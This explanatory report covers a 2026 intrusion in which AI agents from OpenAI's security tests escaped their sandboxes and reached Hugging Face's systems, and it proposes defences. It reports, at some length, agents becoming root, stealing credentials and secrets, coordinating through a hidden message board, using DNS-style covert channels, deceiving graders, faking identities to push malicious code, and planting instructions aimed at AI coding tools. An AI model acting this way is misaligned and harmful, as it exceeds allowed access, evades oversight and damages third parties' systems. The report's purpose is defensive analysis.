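According to the Collective, agents tried on 12 May to steal RubyGems API keys, which let programs publish packages on a user's behalf. OpenAI's statement does not cover this allegation, which is the most serious. With such a key, an agent could have altered a package that people already used. The method could work only if a user with the right version of RubyGems logged in through the right server within an hour of the attack. RubyGems discovered the flaw in July and fixed it. Its team found no evidence that anyone had successfully exploited the flaw, though the Collective could not rule this out.

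OpenAI's agents used RubyGems to reach the internet, and there is good evidence that their code ran on RubyDoc.info's servers. There is no evidence that they altered anyone else's package. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was investigating. According to National Law Review, a Florida lawsuit also cites the case, but the citation is not new evidence.

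RubyDoc.info's part in this is fairly easy to fix. A documentation service should read a package's code without running it where possible, and should run any code it must on a machine without internet access. The agents' code could not then have fetched the documents. Some packages download files while building their documentation, so their authors would have to include those files in the upload.

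### An open-source maintainer under pressure

Open-source projects rely on maintainers, often volunteers, to read proposed changes and decide which to merge. They cannot use hashes and signatures to determine whether to accept a stranger's contribution. In July, an agent tried to persuade a maintainer to merge malicious code.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes an agent that proposed a malicious change to a real project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent, which used Mythos 5, was taking a hacking test at AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

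The maintainer refused to merge the agent's pull request, so by AISI's account the attack did not alter the software. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* nevertheless says that the agent "planted malicious code in a real software project". A pull request is visible on a project's page, but users don't receive its code unless a maintainer merges it. The agent also sent malicious files directly to people. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm.

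AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A single early decision may therefore account for several of the ten.

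People have used the same method successfully. In 2024, a contributor known as Jia Tan hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and needed help. An engineer found the back door only because logging in took about half a second longer than it should have.

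An agent can keep up several fake identities much more easily than a person can. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists have warned against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

A project can require two approvals and count only those from established maintainers, so that creating many new accounts doesn't help an attacker. But many projects have only one maintainer, and two tired reviewers can miss the same well-hidden flaw. Using an AI system as the second reviewer would reduce the workload, but it might follow instructions hidden in the code. The agent in AISI's test also planted such instructions where it expected AI coding tools to read and follow them. An AI reviewer should therefore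 be able to block or question a change, but not approve one by itself.

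## Processing untrusted datasets safely

A service that offers previews has to open nearly every file it receives, whereas an open-source maintainer can turn down a stranger's code. The safest approach is to assume that every dataset is hostile and ensure that an attacker gains very little from a successful attack. One way is to split the dataset worker's job between two programs. A controller has permission to fetch datasets and publish previews, but never interprets a file. A parser interprets the file on a separate machine with no credentials or network connection.

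When the ornithologist uploads her bird sightings, the controller starts a fresh machine and gives it a read-only copy of her table. The parser returns the first hundred rows as plain text. The controller checks the length and form of the result, publishes it and destroys the machine. If the file had been malicious, the attacker would have gained control of a temporary machine containing little except that file.

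The controller can't trust the returned rows either, because a compromised parser can return anything. The rows should be in a format simple enough for a short program to check, and the website should display them only as text.

### Few formats and no outside references

The controller accepts a short list of formats, such as Parquet and plain text tables, and rejects everything else without opening it. A service with many scientific users may also need to accept HDF5. It can refuse HDF5 files that use external storage or related features, as Heber advises, but it has to run this check on the machine that runs the parser.

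OpenAI reports that its research model also tested whether it could use archives at Hugging Face to write files to locations it chose. A parser should refuse any archive entry whose path leads outside the extraction folder.

These rules reduce compatibility. Datasets in unusual formats get no preview, although visitors can still download them. A laboratory whose HDF5 file points to two terabytes of raw readings would have to copy the readings into the file or upload a small sample for the preview.

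### No evaluation of text from a dataset

The parser treats every name, description and setting in a dataset as plain data. A configuration file can specify an option from a fixed list, such as "comma-separated" or "tab-separated", but it cannot contain an expression for the parser to evaluate. This rule would have prevented the template injection.

If a service refused to evaluate templates in uploaded datasets, publishers who use them to describe large archives would have to write out every entry before uploading. Five million entries of 80 bytes each take up 400 megabytes, while the template that generates them might fit in one kilobyte. The rule is easy to adopt in a new service but harder in an existing one, because engineers have to find every library that evaluates text for the service. At Hugging Face, the fsspec library evaluated the templates, and many programmers use it without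 knowing that it supports them.

### A machine for each dataset

A container is a weak boundary for hostile files because all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to get from a container running the package proxy to the host machine.

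A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large companies that run AI models for customers typically use either small virtual machines or a substitute kernel that stands between the program and the real kernel. Much open-source software for AI agents still relies on ordinary containers.

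Starting a virtual machine for every dataset takes time, though less than it used to. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, their software for small virtual machines, could start one in about 125 milliseconds. If a service opened a million datasets a day, the starts would add up to about 35 hours, which would keep one and a half machines busy all day. Loading the parser's software could easily take longer. If it took three seconds each time, the total including the starts would be 868 hours, or 36 machines. The service can avoid most of this by saving a copy of a machine with the software already loaded and starting every job from that copy.

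The machine also needs limits on time, memory and disk space, because a small compressed file can expand until it fills the memory or disk. Some large but harmless datasets will exceed the limits and get no preview.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which audits the tests used to measure AI agents, has a checklist of sandbox permissions that would also suit a parser. The sandboxed program should not run as root or have access to the host machine's controls, and its access to the host's folders should be read-only where possible. The checklist also recommends reviewing permissions for each task instead of using one permissive default for all. These reviews take engineers' time but add almost nothing to running costs.

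### No secrets on the machine

The parser starts with an empty environment. The controller keeps the database and storage credentials, so an attacker who reads the parser's settings finds nothing to use elsewhere. Hugging Face's workers wrote to a database and fetched files themselves. A service built that way would have to move both jobs into the controller, which requires rewriting working software and copying data between two programs.

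Private datasets are an exception because the file itself is secret. Processing each dataset on a new machine mostly solves this problem, since a malicious file never shares a machine with another customer's data.

Moving passwords to a secrets manager, a service that supplies them on request, is not enough if the worker's identity can request them all. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials read 956 secrets from the secrets manager in OpenAI's research environment, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

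### No network and no cloud credentials

The parser's machine has no network connection, which is stricter than blocking web traffic. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the security firm Check Point found that ChatGPT's sandbox for running code blocked web requests but still allowed domain name lookups. Check Point showed that those lookups could carry data and commands in both directions. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

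At Hugging Face, letting workers contact only the company's own platform would have left the agents' control channel open, because the channel ran through a public dataset on that platform.

Without network access, the parser also can't request credentials from the cloud's metadata service. The host should also block the service's address, in case someone later gives the parser network access.

The main drawback of running the parser without network access is that large files take longer to process. The index of a Parquet file is at the end, so a program normally reads that first and then fetches only the rows it needs. A parser without network access needs the whole file copied to it first. Copying 100 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second takes 100 seconds, even if the parser needs only a hundred rows. The controller could instead supply pieces of that one file on request. This is much faster,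 but a compromised parser could use the requests to attack the controller, so the controller should accept only a starting position and a length.

### Short-lived identities and cluster rules

The controller needs an identity to read datasets and publish previews. Each job should get a new identity that can read one dataset, write one preview, and expires within minutes. By contrast, on 9 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment obtained tokens from the package proxy that were valid for a year.

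Issuing an identity for every job requires another service, and previews stop when that service fails. Making the identities expire also doesn't stop someone who has stolen the key that signs them. That key should be kept in a separate signing service. A cluster that processes datasets shouldn't hold keys for the company's private network or source code.

The last layer is admission rules, which let a Kubernetes cluster check every request to create a pod and refuse those that ask for the host's files, processes or network. But storage drivers and monitoring tools often need such access, so engineers must maintain a list of exceptions. Attackers look for these exceptions. Agents at Hugging Face studied the code and permissions of a storage driver about an hour before they first ran a command on a worker. Admission rules also offer little protection against an intruder with full administrator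 rights, who can usually change them.

### The July intrusion against this design

The table compares the design with the stages of the intrusion. Each row assumes that the agents got past the controls in the rows above it.

| Stage in July | Control that would have stopped it | What would have remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading datasets with leaked user tokens | None in this design | Uploading hostile files under other people's names |
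| Reading a worker's secrets through an HDF5 file | Refusing outside references; keeping secrets off the machine | Searching for a reference that the check misses |
| Reading neighbouring memory | None, but the memory would hold no credentials | Reading the parser's own data |
| Running commands through a template | Never evaluating text from a dataset | Running code through a memory error in a parser |
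| Controlling workers through a public dataset | No network connection | Using the machine until its time limit; returning false previews |
| Collecting cloud credentials | No route to the metadata service | Attacking the hypervisor or the controller |
| Becoming root on a node | A virtual machine with no cluster identity | Reaching the node through an unknown hypervisor flaw |
| Gaining administrator rights in several clusters | An identity limited to one job | Reading one dataset and altering its preview until the identity expires |
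| Creating privileged pods | Admission rules | Entering a privileged pod that already exists |
| Joining the private network | Keeping its keys out of the cluster | Reaching whatever the cluster can already contact |
| Forging tokens for internal storage | Keeping the signing key in a separate service | Requesting signatures until someone cuts off access |
| Copying and changing source code | Keeping repository keys out of the cluster | Reading the code that Hugging Face publishes anyway |

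The comparison makes the design look better than it should, because the design was drawn up with knowledge of how the agents got in. Agents facing it would have tried other routes, and the right-hand column suggests where they might have started. Still, the controls aren't specific to AI agents. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the intrusion into seven steps and says that none would have stood out in a security test from 2015. Akamai sells security services, but Hugging Face itself also described the weaknesses as familiar.

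Not every service needs all of these measures at once. A small company should probably start by keeping secrets away from the parser and blocking its network access, because those two steps would have disrupted most of the later stages of the attack, whatever flaw let the agents in. Format checks are also worth having, but they depend on engineers knowing which features are dangerous.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI changed

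Both companies say they have adopted parts of such a design. Their accounts mix finished work with plans, and outsiders have checked only a small part of what they describe.

| Change | Status in the company's account | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face closed the template route | Done | Hacktron studied the fix in the public code |
| Hugging Face changed its handling of HDF5 references | Done | Heber confirms that the change was not in the HDF5 library, but reports no test of it |
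| Hugging Face rebuilt compromised nodes and replaced affected credentials | Done by 16 July, with a wider replacement of secrets under way | Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, but its notice gives no findings from them |
| Hugging Face tightened its admission rules | Done | None reported |
| OpenAI required small virtual machines for workloads in the affected research environment | Ordered on 20 July | None reported |
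| OpenAI removed the package proxy from that environment | Done | None reported |
| OpenAI restricted outbound traffic across its research clusters | Under way in August | None reported |
| JFrog repaired Artifactory | Released | JFrog and OpenAI tested the repairs together |

Hugging Face does not explain in its notice what the new admission rules forbid. The template repair understandably has the best independent support, since outsiders can read it in public code but cannot see a private cluster's settings.

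CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI included suggesting improvements, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention any outsider testing the finished defences by trying to break out of the new sandboxes.

OpenAI's changes address the route its agents took. High-risk model code must now run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI also says technical controls will keep a workload from changing its own network boundaries. This responds to an incident on 19 July, when agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers (which distribute incoming traffic) on OpenAI's public cloud. The load balancers may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

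OpenAI still lets high-risk workloads use a cached internet service when a task needs it, and other research workloads can get permission to fetch live pages through it. On 26 May, agents misused an earlier version of this arrangement, using OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for reaching other sites. OpenAI has since cut back connections to the cache. A service that only returns stored pages would be much safer than one that passes on new requests, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to establish whether the current version can be misused.

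### Many tries against several layers

OpenAI argues for several independent controls because agents would then have to "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". That is true only under some conditions, which a small calculation can show.

Suppose, for illustration, that each try at breaking a layer has a 0.001 probability of success. Suppose also that the agents make 6,280 tries, which is roughly the number of groups into which Hugging Face sorted their actions. The chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.999^6,280, or 99.8%, so a defence that stops 999 tries in 1,000 is almost certain to fail over that many tries.

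Adding a second layer of the same strength can help enormously or hardly at all:

| Arrangement | Chance of getting through in 6,280 tries |
|---|---|
| One layer | 99.8% |
| Two layers that must fail in the same try | 0.6% |
| Two layers, where one breach in ten of the first also opens the second | 47% |
| Two layers breached one after the other, with half the tries for each | 92% |
| Two layers breached one after the other, moving on as soon as the first fails | 98.6% |

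If each layer fails independently with probability 0.001 per try, and both must fail in the same try, the probability per try is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If an agent can break the first layer and keep its access, it can break the layers one at a time. With 3,140 tries for each layer, it breaks each layer with probability 95.7%, and both with probability 0.957 × 0.957, or about 92%.

The 47% figure applies when the layers share a weakness, as they did at Hugging Face, where secrets stolen from one cluster defeated both protections around the source code.

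Layers of defense multiply protection only when a breach of one layer is temporary. In July, the agents mostly worked through the layers one after another, using their message board to build on each other's successes.

Destroying the parser's machine after each job removes the attacker's access and any program they left behind, but they can repeat the break-in on the next machine and use each later attempt to attack the next layer of defense. The breach ends only when somebody repairs the flaw they exploited. Until then, the disposable machine helps mainly by forcing the attacker to repeat the break-in for every job, within a time limit and on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

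Stolen keys can make a breach last longer. Agents regained control of OpenAI's package proxy, and rebuilding every machine would not have stopped them unless OpenAI had also replaced the signing key.

The calculation is too simple to estimate Hugging Face's risk. Some attempts are more promising than others, and agents learn from failures, so the chance of success should rise over time. The 6,280 groups also include work unrelated to breaking a security layer. Still, the gap between 0.6% and 92% depends only on whether the attacker can keep what they have gained.

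### How well sandboxes hold

Marchand and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford measured how well AI models break out of containers. They built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in a container's settings, its software or the kernel. They gave the model a command line inside the container and told it to escape, but didn't tell it which weakness to look for. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still confined.

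The researchers gave each model five runs per task and up to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per run. The largest models usually solved tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour. Many of these tasks involved ordinary configuration mistakes. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, each succeeded in 40% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 26% to 56%. No model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Across all tasks, Claude Opus succeeded in 49% of runs and the smaller Claude Haiku in 18%.

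That changed within about two months of the paper's first publication, when Claude Mythos Preview did so well that the researchers considered the public test saturated. However, they gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Success in the original runs rose steadily with the budget, so part of the improvement may come from longer runs. This offers little reassurance, because an attacker can also pay for longer runs.

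These rates are for containers in which the researchers had planted a weakness. They don't show how often a model can escape from a correctly configured container, and the study excluded attacks on the hypervisor. The study therefore gives good reason not to rely on a hastily configured container, but little direct evidence that a virtual machine would prevent an escape.

A virtual machine can be easy to enter even if its hypervisor is sound. While developing their test, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine layer. They fixed those two by replacing the default keys and disabling password logins.

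OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. On 9 July, two agents separately became root in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls then blocked one of them from the internet, and it got out through the package proxy instead. OpenAI mentions no escape from the virtual machine itself in this episode, but this is only mildly encouraging because the agent had an easier way out and so had little reason to attack the hypervisor.

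*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes the rule that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. An agent that has to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked encryption library may find it easier to break out of the container and read the answers. The rule is hard to apply exactly because nobody can rank two systems by security in advance. But it suggests that a company testing its strongest models on difficult targets needs a better sandbox than one testing weak models on easy targets.

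*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys six papers on escapes and adversarial tests. One of them, RedCode, tested 19 models on more than 4,000 cases to see whether they would run or write risky code. The models were more likely to refuse dangerous actions on the operating system than to refuse code with subtle faults. These refusals can reduce accidents in a company's own tests, but a dataset service can't rely on them, because the attacker chooses the model. SandboxEval is more relevant to a dataset service because it runs untrusted code in a test framework and checks for leaked data, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

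### Testing the pipeline with AI models

A secure pipeline can become insecure when an engineer updates a library or opens a connection to fix an unrelated problem. OpenAI therefore recommends continuous testing with AI agents that try to break a system's most important protections, and says it is developing such tools for its own research environments. An opinion article in SC Media recommends the same for dataset pipelines, and argues that companies should let the agents follow a chain of weaknesses from one system to the next. This is sensible because the worst damage at Hugging Face came from combinations of mistakes that might each have looked minor if reviewed separately.

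The tests are cheap enough to repeat, since many runs in the study by Marchand and colleagues cost about one dollar. But a clean result is weak evidence unless it comes from many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a model escapes in no more than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an escape, which would cost about $3,000. If each run used 40 times as many tokens at the same price per token, the cost would be $120,000. The result would apply only to the model and pipeline version tested.

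An agent that tests a company's security by attacking its systems can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The July intrusion began as a security test. Companies should run these tests on a separate copy of the pipeline, with invented customer data and credentials that work nowhere else. The copy has to match the real system closely, because a test on a copy with the correct permissions would have missed the mistake that gave Hugging Face's connector full rights in its clusters. Keeping the two systems identical is expensive, and engineers will sometimes forget to copy a change.

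Simple tests that don't need an AI model can cover part of that gap. A short program on a real parser machine can try to contact the metadata service, look up a domain name and open another customer's file, then alert an engineer if any attempt succeeds. A company can run it after every change to the pipeline and use the agents to look for weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

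## Detecting and stopping an intrusion by agents

Monitoring software at both Hugging Face and OpenAI picked up the agents' activity as it happened, but neither company acted in time to prevent serious damage. OpenAI staff saw the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Once the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's workers, they had up to 46 hours before the company cut off their network access.

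### The alert at Hugging Face

A platform the size of Hugging Face produces more security records than its staff can read. Hugging Face's detection software passes unusual ones to a language model, which separates likely threats from routine activity. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion by linking several such signals.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 workers. In any hour, a healthy worker has a 1% chance of contacting an unfamiliar website and a 0.5% chance of requesting its machine's cloud credentials. Alerting on each event separately would produce 240 and 120 false alarms a day. If the events are unrelated, alerting only when both happen on the same worker in the same hour would produce an average of 1.2 a day, which a person has time to investigate. In practice, one software update can cause both events, so false alarms would be more common than this.

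The agents' activity was hard to detect from any single event. Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem for the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. In his summary of it for SANS, a security training organisation, he writes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. noze adds that the agents sent their commands through well-known public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses at one of them, so filters that look for disreputable websites had nothing to flag.

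The alert probably did not reach the people on call promptly. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, several security tools produced signals, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody saw the full attack while it was running. This seems to contradict the notice, which says that correlating signals exposed the attack. Most likely, the software linked some of the signals but gave them too low a priority to wake anyone. knightmare (2026), in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, states that the linked signals never escalated to the on-call staff, but the post is a pseudonymous retelling, so it adds little evidence.

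Hugging Face's own fix supports the same reading. The company says a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and the agents did most of their work inside its systems on a Saturday and a Sunday. None of these accounts gives the time a person first responded, so it is unclear how long the alert went unanswered.

### Missed warnings at OpenAI

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes no response to this. Closing the board then could also have changed what later models learned. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a highly persistent experimental model on 11 June, and that this model could read messages left by earlier models. It was apparently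 the research model that later led the intrusion.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines to find services that answer. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package proxy as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents in a hacking exam are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so an alarm that would be serious elsewhere may have looked normal. But the responders already knew that the agents were using the proxy to reach other systems, which was not part of the exam. OpenAI would have lost some test results by stopping the run, but continuing it let the agents keep the administrator rights they had gained over the proxy the evening before. By 29 June they were running their own code on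 the proxy.

The run continued until the agents' activity put the proxy out of service late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the proxy offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Responders had identified the agents' message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI repaired the flaw but did not correct the agents' behaviour before resuming its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

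Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That qualification applies better to the observation in May than to the decision on 27 June. However a court might judge that decision, the staff who made it already had the most important facts.

### The alert of 19 July

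OpenAI reports no alert about the attack on Hugging Face. The discovery began on 19 July, six days after that attack ended, with an alert about different agents' activity inside OpenAI. A monitoring tool had detected unusual requests to OpenAI's identity system from accounts connected with the package proxy.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | |
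| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents become root on a host machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:35 | Agents use a privileged pod to try to open a copy of a machine's disk | 4 h 32 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the proxy | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

Much of the damage that day therefore came after the alert. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI does not say whether staffing affected its response, but agents work as fast on weekends as on weekdays.

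### How the companies connected their investigations

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored in the user account at Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

Credentials are long random strings, so the companies could not have found the same two by coincidence. There could still have been two intruders, because the agents had kept some of their files in public places where somebody else could have found the credentials. OpenAI therefore wrote in its report that the match made a single incident possible. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up the hostname of OpenAI's package proxy and the same Organization 1 account. A stranger who had found leaked credentials would have had little reason to leave traces of OpenAI's internal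 proxy.

The companies had been in contact since 17 July, when OpenAI enquired as a customer. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname and shared it then, OpenAI might have recognised its own proxy before the damage of 19 July. Companies often withhold such details during an investigation to avoid alerting the attacker. Sharing a list of suspicious hostnames privately with large customers would carry some of that risk, but it could save days.

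### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face gave its analysis models the full log of the attackers' actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The models produced a timeline, a list of the credentials involved, and indicators of compromise (addresses and other traces that help defenders recognise an attack elsewhere). They also separated actions that had done damage from those that had not. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

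Much of the material was unreadable at first because, according to noze, the agents had compressed their data, split it into pieces and scrambled it with a key, using an operation called XOR. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Scrambling 1011 with the key 0110 gives 1101, and applying the same key again restores 1011. The agents used one key for the whole campaign, so anyone who found it could unscramble everything. GLM-5.2 decoded the data and helped Hugging Face build an interface for browsing the agents' actions.

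The readable evidence was also confusing because, according to SANS, it was full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Hugging Face could not reliably tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This approach wastes effort on healthy machines, but responders don't have to decide which suspicious files are dangerous.

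Hugging Face described some of the activity as "decoy" in its notice, which suggests an attempt to mislead investigators. Lee thinks the agents left misleading traces without meaning to. OpenAI saw attempts to deceive the automated graders but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, which favours Lee's explanation.

Hugging Face does not give an error rate for its models' work. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes with similar records. A model that reads an attacker's log could also follow instructions planted in it. Hugging Face gained some protection against both problems by matching the agents' logs with the platform's own records, which do not depend on a model's interpretation.

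### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models hosted by their developers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. noze identifies two of the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that the safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one.

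It is hard to tell from the text of a request whether someone is investigating an attack or preparing one. A responder may need to know how a piece of exploit code works and whether it would have succeeded on a particular machine, and an attacker who wants to reuse the code needs the same information.

GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines, so no provider could block the work and the credentials in the log stayed inside Hugging Face.

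### The dispute over refusals

In its notice, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let responders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue has a commercial interest in this view because his company's business depends on open models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would handle.

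The administration had given providers a reason to be strict. Forlini reports that in June it used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own safeguards.

The argument widened to the release of open models. On 27 July, the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance and cited the Hugging Face case as proof that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), alliance members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter against premature restrictions on such models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open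 models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, open access may well help the attackers more. He wants models to be tested rigorously before release to settle whether open models raise the risk.

The case strongly supports Hugging Face's advice to keep a tested model ready, but it is much weaker evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Refusals kept one team of responders from using its first choice of tools, but the case cannot show how many attackers the same refusals have stopped. The agents in this attack ran on OpenAI's own models with the safeguards reduced, so the attack was not due to an open model or a weakness in a commercial safeguard.

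A refusal also matters less when the attacker can use an equally capable model instead. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If that is right, a refusal by a hosted model at that level does little to stop an attacker who can run GLM-5.2. Refusals by stronger models, such as Mythos 5, still deny the attacker capabilities that GLM-5.2 lacks.

Trusted-access schemes offer a partial solution by vetting the customer as well as the request. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names two that were already running in July, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Hugging Face's notice doesn't mention whether the company had applied to either.

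Such schemes help most when a security team is approved before an attack. They also make an approved account more valuable to steal, and the customer still has to send its logs to the provider. SANS recommends using a tested open-weight model rather than relying on a provider to make an exception. That is sound advice for companies with the hardware to run one, but smaller companies may have to depend on approved access or an outside specialist.

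### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of an intruder. Decoys could help with the problem Hugging Face had, that individual signals looked too minor to escalate. SANS reports that the post-mortem recommends fake accounts, fake package registries and whole fake clusters, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research environment.

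The agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure. If they had included a decoy credential and an agent had tried it immediately, Hugging Face could have received a clear alarm about 11 hours before the first command ran on a worker. A parser machine should hold no real credentials, but it can safely hold a decoy that gives access to nothing.

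Adding decoys makes an intrusion more likely to be detected. If a server holds nine real keys and one decoy, an agent that tries five of the ten at random will use the decoy half the time. With three decoys among twelve keys, the chance that five tries include at least one decoy rises to 84%. Agents can warn each other about a decoy, but usually only after one of them has tried it and set off the alarm. The main drawback is the work of keeping decoys looking current. Engineers also sometimes use one by mistake.

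### Revoking access and stopping the agents

After an alarm, responders have to remove everything the intruder could use to return. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and six pods that agents had created. It also disabled 311 repositories on the proxy that agents had used for messages. Missing one administrator account could have let the agents back in. Replacing credentials quickly can interrupt legitimate services that still use the old ones, so companies should practise it beforehand.

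OpenAI also needed time to stop the agents. It began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July but did not fully block new ones until the next day. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version from the same family.

OpenAI is now developing a switch that can halt every run of a given test, type of agent or type of work. The switch will miss any run that the company has failed to record or has mislabelled. According to SANS's summary, the post-mortem also recommends giving each agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who has the authority to shut it down.

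### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the paged teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's report, staff make this decision, although CyberScoop describes the pause as automatic. OpenAI is still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

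Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to pause the run because they had confirmed that the alert was real. If the same rule had applied on 19 July and staff had received that day's alert immediately, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the agents, and it made this estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

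The rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents a day and the monitoring wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000. Staff would receive 20 false pages a day and spend ten hours on them, at half an hour each. They might then start dismissing alerts too quickly. If the rate were one in 100,000, they would receive a false page about every five days. OpenAI's report does not give the actual rate.

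The monitoring also works best when agents write down what they intend to do. OpenAI found that the models in this case wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the graders. If a later model plans an attack without writing about it, staff will have to rely more on its actions, and on 27 June the agents' actions were not enough to persuade staff to stop the run.

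## Legal liability of the company that runs the agent

*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the agents' conduct would probably have violated US anti-hacking law if a human had done it. But that law applies to people who enter a computer on purpose. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the company did not learn of the intrusion until a week after it ended.

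Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI liable must either show that a person at the company had the necessary knowledge or sue on grounds that don't require it. A non-profit and the attorneys general of Florida and California have sued. No ruling on whether OpenAI broke any law had been reported by 17 November 2026.

### What the anti-hacking laws require

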